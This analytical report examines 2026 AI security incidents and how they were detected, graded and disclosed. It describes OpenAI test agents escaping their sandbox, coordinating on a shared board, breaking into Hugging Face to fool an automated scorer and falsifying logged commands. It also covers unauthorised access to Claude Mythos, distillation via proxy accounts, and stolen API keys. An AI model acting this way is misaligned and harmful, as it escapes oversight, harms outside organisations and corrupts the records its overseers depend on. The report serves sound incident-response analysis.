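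On July 13 they also regained administrator rights over OpenAI's Artifactory, eight days after responders had found the earlier takeover. OpenAI noticed neither intrusion at the time. The company had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they were not running on these evaluations. Nobody at OpenAI graded the severity of the worst part of the sequence, because nobody there knew it was happening.

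### From the second alert to disclosure

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI discovered its own role about a week after the breach.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's identity permissions, and this alert led to the discovery. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They also took over the machine Artifactory ran on and created another administrator account.

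On the same day, agents built on a different internal model regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store. This is good evidence for treating July 13 and July 19 as one continuing incident, because the later agents didn't have to find a new way in.

At that point OpenAI still saw no connection with Hugging Face. Responders made the link on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

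OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day. In its public disclosure on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident". Only 24 days earlier, on June 27, on-call staff had advised that the run could continue. The attack on Hugging Face explains part of this change in assessment, but OpenAI already knew by then about the message board, the sandbox escape and the movement through internal systems.

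OpenAI told the victim within a day of understanding what had happened. The longer delay came earlier, while OpenAI held facts that nobody had put together. Whatever European or state law required, a reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have covered that earlier delay.

### Model weights

OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents accessed model weights. It says the activity did not affect customer data, product functionality or availability, but none of those categories clearly includes weights. In its account of July 19, it lists the stored secrets, cloud permissions and internal systems that the agents reached, but doesn't say whether any of them could have given access to stored weights.

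By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all work involving the family of internal models mainly responsible for the attack and restricted their weights. It found and shut down one more saved version on July 29. It also moved the saved versions into restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. These steps don't imply that anyone stole the weights. OpenAI was containing the model that had carried out the attack, which a company would do even if it were certain that nobody had copied the weights.

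Not knowing whether weights were taken should count against giving an incident a low score. The agents had administrator access to a research cluster and a large set of secrets, which put them closer to valuable files than an intruder on an office laptop would be. This doesn't prove they could have taken a model, but it meant that on July 19 a responder had to treat the theft of weights as possible until someone had checked.

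### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators also found evidence that this was a single campaign. The agents divided work and agreed on signals for holding or vetoing an action. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. A security team that counted each agent as a separate intruder would have recorded hundreds of incidents and missed that they were connected.

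METR reports that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrects the first public account, from July, in which OpenAI said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The attack's grade is the same under either motive, because the access was unauthorised.

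In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents falsified entries so that the log showed one command while a different one ran. All the examples METR found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified transcripts unless OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones it gave METR. A team grading an incident from logs needs to know whether the intruder can edit them.

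METR's investigation can't show whether OpenAI graded the early events properly. OpenAI set the investigation's scope as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The agreed questions didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise or the company's response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it didn't check the account of June 27 or the decision to restart.

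METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. There was so much text that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they acknowledge that they might not have caught it misleading them. The counts of agents and messages look reliable, but the finer judgements about what agents were trying to do deserve more caution.

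### Negligence or hindsight

Many security specialists saw the episode as a failure of incident response as much as of containment. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an article from the security advisory firm IANS, Jake Williams argued that OpenAI's team clearly knew its agents were exploiting Artifactory but then failed to add the monitoring that would have caught the next attempt. He called this "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit welcomed OpenAI's publication of the report but thought the details made the company look worse.

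OpenAI has responded that the signs are clearer in hindsight. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The companion post, published the same day, says they "should have" done so, and names weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated early warnings as one of the causes. The post concedes most of what critics say about escalation, but not that OpenAI was negligent.

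OpenAI can fairly argue that criticism of how it handled May 8 relies on hindsight, since a single agent tried something and failed. The same defence covers the particular flaws that agents used after the rebuild, because JFrog didn't know about them and OpenAI could hardly have fixed them on July 6. The defence is much weaker for June 27, because the responders identified the message board and the route through the network that day and could see, without knowing about Hugging Face, that the agents had left their test.

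Williams's criticism of the July 5 response also holds even if the flaws were unknown. A team that has just seen agents take over a service can watch that service more closely without knowing how they will attack it next. OpenAI did block some routes and restrict requests rather than simply switching everything back on. But agents reached the internet within a day of the restart, and eleven days passed before an alert led anyone to investigate.

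In August, 15 state attorneys general sent a letter asking for more details, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an account of the technical report. Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena, and California has since brought a civil suit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack foreseeable in a statement reported by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber in *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. He said OpenAI had chosen to run models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed test environment and without enough supervision.

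According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper article citing NBC News, California also alleges in the suit that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but that it made only 27 public. What these numbers mean depends on what the parties count as an incident. Leaving out the other cases might be defensible if they were mostly failed attempts like the one on May 8, but it would be much harder to defend if they included successful access to other people's systems.

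### The new thresholds

OpenAI has changed how it detects and escalates this kind of behaviour. Its monitors now examine agents' reasoning and actions for problems such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI requires monitoring for training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more powerful Astra models, it also requires monitoring when people inside the company use them with tools.

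| Response | Condition or time limit | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notify security and research staff | Within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up concerning activity | A goal |
| Page staff at any hour | The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary | In use |
| Pause the activity | Staff can't establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false | Expected of staff |
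| End the run automatically | Staff don't answer the page within a short period | In development |
| Escalate according to severity | Set types of behaviour, each with a required response | In development |

CyberScoop described unresolved problems as pausing the work automatically. OpenAI's own wording is weaker, since for now a person still has to do it.

The most important change is that staff who receive a page are now expected to stop the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The responders that day could hardly have shown that the alert was false, because they had just confirmed what the agents were doing.

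The time limits would also have mattered on July 19. If the notification had taken 30 minutes and the check another 30, the pause would have come at about 13:00, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so detecting it is an easier test than detecting the next one will be. METR's investigation did not cover the claim.

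The planned severity framework lists three kinds of behaviour that may call for escalation: attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another organisation's security controls. The failed attempt of May 8 would fall under the first and the message board under the second. Under the framework, the agents' behaviour could therefore have been escalated almost from the beginning, without anyone counting repeated attempts.

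OpenAI's review found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the relevant training runs went on. If every such attempt pages someone, staff will see so many alerts that they may start treating them as routine, as may have happened on June 27. OpenAI hasn't published a threshold number of attempts for raising the grade, or an estimate of how many alerts it expects. IANS advisers recommend comparing activity across sessions because some actions look suspicious only in combination. OpenAI's plan mentions coordination across runs, but OpenAI hasn't published a rule for adding up separate events.

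OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will specify which teams must take part and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. This addresses a cause of the earlier failure, because an event that involves both security and model training can easily end up with neither team responsible for it. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach primarily as a security issue and only later as a result of misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks.

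The plan is vaguer about people outside OpenAI. It covers notifying affected parties "where appropriate" and sets no deadline.

Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on September 20 an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites, so its exact trigger is unclear. Stopping the run alone was a much stronger response to one agent reaching the internet than anything OpenAI is known to have done in May.

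### Two other delays

While agents were spreading through Artifactory in June, another experimental OpenAI model got into an Australian government service, according to *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The model had been asked to find how much public money the state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't find the figures, it gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, ran commands there and downloaded internal files and credentials. OpenAI says it did not reach patient records.

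OpenAI published an apology on September 28, about three months after the access, and admitted that it should have given the authorities its first findings sooner. The delay with Hugging Face was different, because OpenAI spoke up within a day of making the connection, whereas in the Australian case it waited when it already had findings to share. The owner of a system needs an early warning to replace stolen credentials and check for further damage, even though a company may want to complete its investigation before contacting a government.

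The list of affected Australian bodies was also still growing. On October 4, OpenAI added a fifth, the National Parks and Wildlife Service of New South Wales. An early notice would have been incomplete, and OpenAI would have had to correct it. OpenAI is now setting up a group of independent Australian experts to recommend, by the end of the year, better ways of reporting such incidents.

Anthropic also had a long gap between incident and disclosure. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, in events dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The oldest event was at least about three months old when the public heard of it. That gap doesn't show how long Anthropic had known about the events. If it found them only in July, it had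 a problem with detection more than with reporting.

Meta made a similar admission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that both companies came forward in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests that this public breach led other developers to search their own records or publish what they already had.

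## Unpermitted use of Claude Mythos Preview and the distillation campaigns

OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. In two other cases from 2026, people repeatedly used Anthropic's Claude models without permission but, as far as outsiders know, did not take the weights. One case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, so even one unauthorised use was serious. The other was a set of distillation campaigns in which most individual uses looked like ordinary business, and the problem became visible only when Anthropic linked thousands of accounts.

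### Access on launch day

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that, in testing, the model found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks. Anthropic therefore gave it only to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

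A small group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on April 21, citing documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The group used a private Discord channel where members look for information about unreleased AI models.

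According to extracts from Bloomberg's report on Slashdot, one person involved worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and already had permission to use some of those models and the related software. The group then guessed the online address of Mythos from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. If this account is right, Anthropic was relying partly on keeping the address secret, because someone with permissions meant for other work could also use Mythos if they found the address.

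The address format had reportedly leaked in an earlier breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, hackers got into Mercor through a compromised open-source tool and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Bloomberg withheld the name of the contractor whose permissions the group used, so it isn't clear whether Mercor was otherwise involved.

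The group tried several approaches before one worked, according to the trade site VKTR. It then used Mythos regularly and gave Bloomberg a live demonstration, so the access lasted at least two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that, according to Bloomberg, the group still had access when the story came out.

Bloomberg's source said the group had avoided cybersecurity tasks and asked for things like simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also claimed the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the incident may have started before April 7, because the group could have gained access to those models earlier.

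Everything Bloomberg described is consistent with the group sending requests to a running model, which neither requires nor provides a copy of the weights. Some of the coverage, however, could give the impression that the group found the model's files. Futurism, for example, wrote that the group had guessed where Mythos was stored online.

### What Anthropic confirmed

On April 22, the day after Bloomberg's story, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor environment, meaning systems in which an outside company worked with its models. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

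Futurism gave a stronger version of the statement, in which Anthropic had found no evidence of any unauthorised access to Mythos. CBS's weaker version is more credible, because SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) and The Next Web report the statement in much the same way. The difference matters because a company can truthfully report no effect on its own systems while outsiders spend two weeks using its most restricted model through someone else's systems.

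Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation, so outsiders don't know when the access ended, which vendor it came through, or whether the claim about other unreleased models is true. The claim that nobody ran cybersecurity prompts also depends on Bloomberg's source. Anthropic could check this claim if either company kept the prompts.

The case became public because someone close to the group talked to a journalist. Anthropic said it was looking into "a report claiming unauthorized access". It may have used that wording because it learned of the problem from Bloomberg, or it could have been legal caution.

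David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion, and the Discord group had help from someone with valid permissions. Another intruder would have needed similar help or another way in. He had better support for his other point, that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies and that each additional person made a leak more likely.

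### Grading two weeks of harmless use

Unauthorised use of a restricted model violates the developer's security policy, so under NIST's definition the access was an incident from the first prompt. It was also a near miss, meaning a serious incident could have happened but did not. The model could write attacks on widely used software, but the group reportedly used it to make websites.

The case would rate near the bottom of NIST's old impact scales because no service stopped, the group is not known to have taken confidential files, and staff could end the access by disabling an account. RAND's attacker classes aren't much help either, because the contractor's worker would count as an insider, in the middle of the scale, whether the login gave access to an old chatbot or to Mythos.

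It is better to grade the case by what the intruders could have done while they had access. They chose to stay away from cybersecurity, but Anthropic had no control over that choice. The case therefore deserves a high grade, at least until someone has checked the prompts. The grade could reasonably be lowered if the records confirmed that the group had only built websites.

Two weeks of regular use should still count as one incident. The same people used the same permissions and the same weakness, and nobody has reported that the access stopped and started again. Counting each session separately would produce a long list of trivial entries and hide how long the access stayed open, which is more important.

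The Mercor breach should remain a separate incident. Tom's Hardware attributes it to the hacking group Lapsus$, which deliberately targeted Mercor, and published accounts don't suggest that the Discord group took part. Anthropic's file on Mythos should list the breach as related because it supplied information that made the later access easier. Anthropic had also exposed details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database before the launch, apparently in the configuration mistake of March 2026. That lapse has no reported role in the April access, but it is another reason for Anthropic to review how it protects unreleased models.

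### What the vendor should have reported

The contract between Anthropic and the vendor isn't public. The press accounts mention no warning from the vendor to Anthropic, but the vendor could have given one privately. We can still work out what a vendor in this position should report, and how soon.

The group made failed attempts before it got access. If it guessed addresses through the vendor's systems, the logs may show one account requesting addresses unrelated to its assigned work. One wrong address could be a typing mistake, but several that follow Anthropic's naming pattern, requested on the day a restricted model comes out, would justify alerting Anthropic that day.

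The first successful use needed a much faster warning. A reasonable limit would be one hour after the vendor notices that someone has reached a restricted model without permission, the same limit federal agencies have for reporting to CISA. The vendor wouldn't need to know yet who was behind the account or what they wanted. The first notice could give the account, the model, the earliest use found so far and whether the access was still open. A list of the people involved, their prompts and any other models they reached could follow within days.

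The vendor has good reason to send that notice before finishing its own investigation. It can suspend the accounts it knows about, but Anthropic can shut off Mythos for the whole vendor environment and search for the same activity elsewhere.

Detecting the misuse is harder, because a contractor who logs in with valid credentials and asks a model to build a website appears to be doing normal work. The vendor knows which tasks it gave each person and Anthropic knows which organisations should have Mythos, so neither can reliably spot the misuse without the other's information. Anthropic would have to tell the vendor in advance who, if anyone, may use a restricted model, and the vendor would have to compare that list with actual use. A daily comparison could have found the access by April 8, almost two weeks before Bloomberg's story.

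Without such a check, a deadline for notice would achieve little. The Next Web called the case a vendor security failure as much as a failure in how Anthropic governed its model. Anthropic could also have prevented the unauthorised access by requiring a separate permission for Mythos, so that guessing the address would not have been enough to get in.

Even a developer's list of approved users may be out of date. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust — and then its flagship product* describes a later dispute over who had Mythos, with no known connection to the Discord group. According to unnamed officials, Anthropic gave the Trump administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive the model, then disclosed that roughly 50 more already had it and took days to identify them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties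 to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that Anthropic had withheld the company's name. Anthropic had approved all of these users, but a developer that takes days to identify them will also struggle to recognise someone it never approved.

Developers can't leave detection entirely to their partners. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by the company's own models during tests built by a single evaluation partner. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its own transcripts.

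Mercor's position was different, because it apparently held information that helped intruders reach a model elsewhere. Such a company might concentrate on the personal data it lost and give little thought to a naming format, which looks harmless on its own. Only the developer can judge what access such a detail would give. A useful notice would therefore list every kind of developer information in the stolen files, including details that seem unimportant, and arrive early enough for the developer to change the addresses before the next launch.

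### The distillation campaigns

The Mythos group had to find a hidden model. The companies in the distillation case wanted models that Anthropic already sold, but Anthropic would not accept them as customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which The Hacker News (2026) attributes to legal, regulatory and security risks.

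According to Anthropic, the companies got round this ban through proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models. A proxy service spreads its customers' requests over a large network of accounts, some with Anthropic and others on cloud platforms that offer Claude. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This method differs from stealing paying customers' keys, which leaves the account holder with the bill.

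| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Evidence Anthropic gives for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
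| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Request metadata is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as when it was sent and from where. Anthropic doesn't say which items identified the researchers.

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies in the West, accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges, but some of its requests may have been unusually valuable. It asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces material for teaching another model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of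 how much capability a campaign copied.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is good evidence that the traffic was centrally directed, because thousands of independent customers would be unlikely to switch together so quickly.

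Anthropic doesn't say how soon after detection it closed MiniMax's accounts. Watching them longer would have revealed more about the operation, but it would also have let MiniMax collect more answers. Someone with authority should make that choice explicitly.

### Why one account looks harmless

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. A programmer who uses Claude heavily could plausibly reach that number in a few weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so the daily rate per account could have been lower than that of many honest customers.

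Average use per account also differed widely between the campaigns. Anthropic attributes "hundreds" of accounts to Moonshot, so even if there were 999, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. The accounts used by DeepSeek and MiniMax averaged only about 570. A limit on each account's total might have caught some of Moonshot's accounts while missing most of the others. RAND's SL3 limit on queries has the same weakness, since it does little against someone with 20,000 sets of credentials.

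Reading individual prompts isn't enough to identify a distillation campaign. Anthropic gives an example, similar to many prompts it saw, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide well-supported insights with complete reasoning. A consultancy might send the same prompt for legitimate work. It became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

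An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of unit matters. Suppose a developer reviews any account that sends more than 1,000 similar prompts in a week. A company that wants a million answers that week can send 50 prompts from each of 20,000 accounts, and no account comes near the threshold. But if those accounts are split evenly among 200 payment cards and the developer counts prompts by card, every card exceeds the threshold with 5,000 prompts.

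Adding accounts together also catches innocent customers. A university might pay for 100 students with one card, and if they all do the same coursework, their prompts will look alike. Requiring a second signal, such as coordinated timing, helps less than it seems to, because students in one class also work at the same hours. Crossing such a threshold should therefore start a human review rather than close the accounts automatically. Anthropic can't just exempt universities, because educational accounts were among the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. In response, it has tightened checks on these accounts, startups and security research programmes.

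### From linked accounts to a named company

Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic can show that accounts work together, but they do not necessarily show which company is using them. With proxy services, the common operator may be the reseller, whose other customers have nothing to do with distillation. If Anthropic had attributed the whole network of 20,000 accounts to one AI company, it would have blamed that company for requests from the reseller's other customers.

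Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases with help from partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It says it has high confidence in all three attributions. Metadata that matches an employee's public profile is much stronger evidence than a shared internet provider, but it doesn't show whether the employee was acting for the company. A campaign of 3.4 million exchanges is unlikely to have been a private project, however. The smaller DeepSeek campaign could more easily have been the initiative of a few researchers, but its synchronised accounts suggest more organisation than that.

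Anthropic didn't include the underlying metadata in its post, so readers can't check the attributions. It also competes with the companies it accuses. The general description of the method is detailed enough to be credible, but independent confirmation would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's own confidence.

Identifying the customer also lowers the threshold for detecting a violation. Anthropic bars these companies from using Claude commercially, so a single exchange is enough if Anthropic knows that DeepSeek sent it. Otherwise, Anthropic can detect the violation only from a pattern across exchanges. Once Anthropic connects them, hundreds of earlier exchanges that looked harmless become part of the same campaign, and the incident's start date moves back to the first of them. A reporting deadline that runs from awareness would start only when Anthropic made that connection.

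Anthropic counted three campaigns, one for each company. Counting by account would have given about 24,000 violations, and counting by proxy network might have given another number. Counting by company makes the most sense for judging harm because it shows how much each company obtained. For stopping the access, it is more useful to count by network, since a reseller can sell a company new accounts after its old ones are closed.

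### Breach of terms or security incident

People disagree about whether this kind of copying belongs with security incidents. The press used stronger legal language than Anthropic did. The Hacker News described the extraction as illegal, and Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alleged a violation of corporate law. In its post, Anthropic called the extraction illicit, and the rules it cited were its terms of service and regional restrictions.

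The case for treating distillation as a commercial matter is fairly strong. Nobody broke into a server or took a file. Claude provided the service Anthropic sells, and the shared payment methods suggest that somebody was paying for it. Distillation is also a normal technique, and Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune asked where standard industry practice begins. On this view, Anthropic has a dispute with customers who lied about who they were, and it can close their accounts or sue.

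Anthropic argues that distillation is a security problem because a company that trains a new model on Claude's answers can copy some of Claude's ability without its safeguards. Those safeguards are meant to stop Claude from helping people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If the company then publishes the model, anyone can use it. Anthropic adds that governments could use such models for military purposes or surveillance, and that distillation weakens American export controls, which are meant to preserve a lead in AI.

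Anthropic predicts that distilled models are "unlikely" to keep the safeguards, but its post reports no tests of the three companies' models. The danger also depends on which abilities the companies copied. Coding and tool use could help with cyberattacks, but tactful answers about Chinese party leaders have little to do with weapons. Anthropic also has a policy interest, since it has long supported export controls and uses the campaigns to argue that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show that those controls are failing.

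The argument from irreversibility doesn't depend on a prediction about weapons. Closing an account stops further copying, but Anthropic can't recover the answers a company has already collected or remove what a model has learned from them. In that respect distillation is closer to stolen weights than to stolen compute. The loss is usually smaller than with stolen weights, because the copy is a different model that may be worse than the original, and the company still has to pay to train it. A reporting duty that depends on the exfiltration of model weights, a category in the EU's rules, could exclude distillation entirely.

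A single fraudulent account can be an incident under NIST's definition, but that doesn't mean a security team should investigate every customer who breaks the terms. It would be sensible to leave isolated accounts to the staff who handle ordinary abuse, and to involve the security team when there is evidence of coordination and an effort to avoid detection. The seriousness of the case would then depend on what the campaign copied. Deception is a better reason to involve the security team than distillation itself, because an honest customer may train a small model on Claude's answers without realising that the terms forbid it.

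Treating a campaign as a security incident also makes it easier to justify sharing evidence. The traffic ran through several cloud platforms and Anthropic's own service, so a platform might see a few hundred ordinary-looking customers and have no reason to act. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", but doesn't name the authorities or say how quickly it tells them. The cloud providers also need to send information back, since an account that looks harmless to them may share a payment card or a pattern of requests with hundreds of accounts Anthropic has already banned.

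## Hijacked cloud accounts and computing clusters

The proxy services in the distillation campaigns opened their own accounts with Anthropic. Other resellers use accounts stolen from paying customers. The owner may first learn of the theft from an unexpected bill and may mistake it for an accounting problem. If the finance department disputes the charge without telling the security team, nobody may ever record the intrusion.

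Bills also fail to reveal many intrusions. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) puts the price of renting an A100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, at $3 to $4 an hour. An intruder who uses eight of them for a 48-hour weekend costs the owner between $1,152 and $1,536, which a company that trains models could easily overlook. A company that owns its machines gets no extra cloud charge and may notice only that its own jobs run more slowly.

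### Stolen keys

Cloud companies host large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and charge customers to use them. A customer's software often identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who has the key can use the models at the customer's expense. Keys leak when programmers leave them in code they publish, or when intruders get into servers that store them.

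The security firm Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes thieves who took cloud credentials from a system running vulnerable web software and used them to target ten hosted model services. Sysdig concluded that the thieves meant to sell the access to other criminals and leave the account owner with the bill.

Later that year, Sysdig reported in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* that requests rose tenfold during July 2024. The number of internet addresses involved had doubled over the first half of the year. Neither figure measures the number of victims, so a few thieves making heavier use of the same accounts could explain much of the rise in requests. According to CyberInsider, most of the prompts were for role-playing conversations, and many of the attacks came from countries such as Russia, where big technology companies restrict access to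 their models.

CyberInsider also reported that the cost to a victim could exceed $100,000 a day. That figure is an estimate by Sysdig, which sells cloud security, and does not come from a victim's bill.

The same theft can be recorded in three different ways. The customer may treat it as fraud and ask for a refund, while the provider's abuse team treats it as a breach of the terms of use. A security team would call it an intrusion. Under NIST's definition, it is an incident as soon as someone uses the stolen key, however small the charge.

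### Microsoft and Storm-2139

One case went from misuse to intrusion to organised crime within five months. The details come mainly from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which contains the company's allegations, not a court's findings.

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content on its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models. At that point, the customers themselves could have been breaking the rules. Microsoft then found that the keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It still doesn't know exactly how the thieves got all the keys.

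Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), describes it as a network of creators, providers and end users. Some of them resold the access with instructions for making harmful images. The complaint describes a program for requesting images and a relay server that passed the requests to Microsoft with the stolen keys attached. The group allegedly made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

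CyberScoop reported in *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* that Microsoft sued ten people on December 19, 2024, under laws on computer fraud, copyright, trademarks and racketeering. By February 2025, Microsoft had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complications if there were also criminal proceedings.

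The defendants include three people who used the stolen access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft sued them because they had no permission to use the service. But it had discovered the scheme through prohibited content, so thieves who asked only for harmless pictures might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The Discord group that used Mythos to build websites seems to have counted on harmless requests escaping notice.

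Under Microsoft's abuse rules, repeated abuse counts against the customer. Automated monitoring tracks how often harmful content appears in a customer's requests and how severe it is, and staff may review what it flags. Once confirmed abuse reaches a threshold, which the complaint doesn't specify, Microsoft emails the customer. Most customers can then explain or fix the problem, but if the abuse is severe or recurring, Microsoft may suspend them without giving them that chance.

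A company whose keys are stolen twice could therefore look like a repeat offender. The customer agreement also makes the customer responsible for "any use" that breaks the terms, which on a plain reading could include use by a thief. The complaint doesn't say that Microsoft penalised any of the victims.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law and the one Microsoft sued under, treats repetition differently because it adds up losses over a year. To sue, Microsoft relied on losses of at least $5,000 within one year. It counted months of work by staff and outside lawyers, and said that the services the group obtained were also worth more than $5,000. If a court counted stolen compute as a loss, one weekend at $1,152 would fall short, but five such weekends in a year would total $5,760. Reaching the threshold allows a victim to sue but doesn't require the victim to tell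 anyone.

In its account of the discovery, Microsoft doesn't say when it told the customers or whether any of them had already noticed odd charges. The public learned of the case in January 2025, more than five months after the discovery, when Masada announced in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the court had unsealed the complaint. Secrecy can be justified while a company tries to identify the thieves, but a customer needs to know at once that its key has been stolen so that it can cancel the key.

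### The ShadowRay campaigns

An outsider doesn't need a key to use a cluster that accepts jobs from anyone. Ray is free software that spreads AI work across many machines. Its maker, Anyscale, designed it to run any code submitted to it and expects users to keep it on a closed network. Many users leave its control page open to the internet without a login, so anyone who finds the page can run jobs on the cluster.

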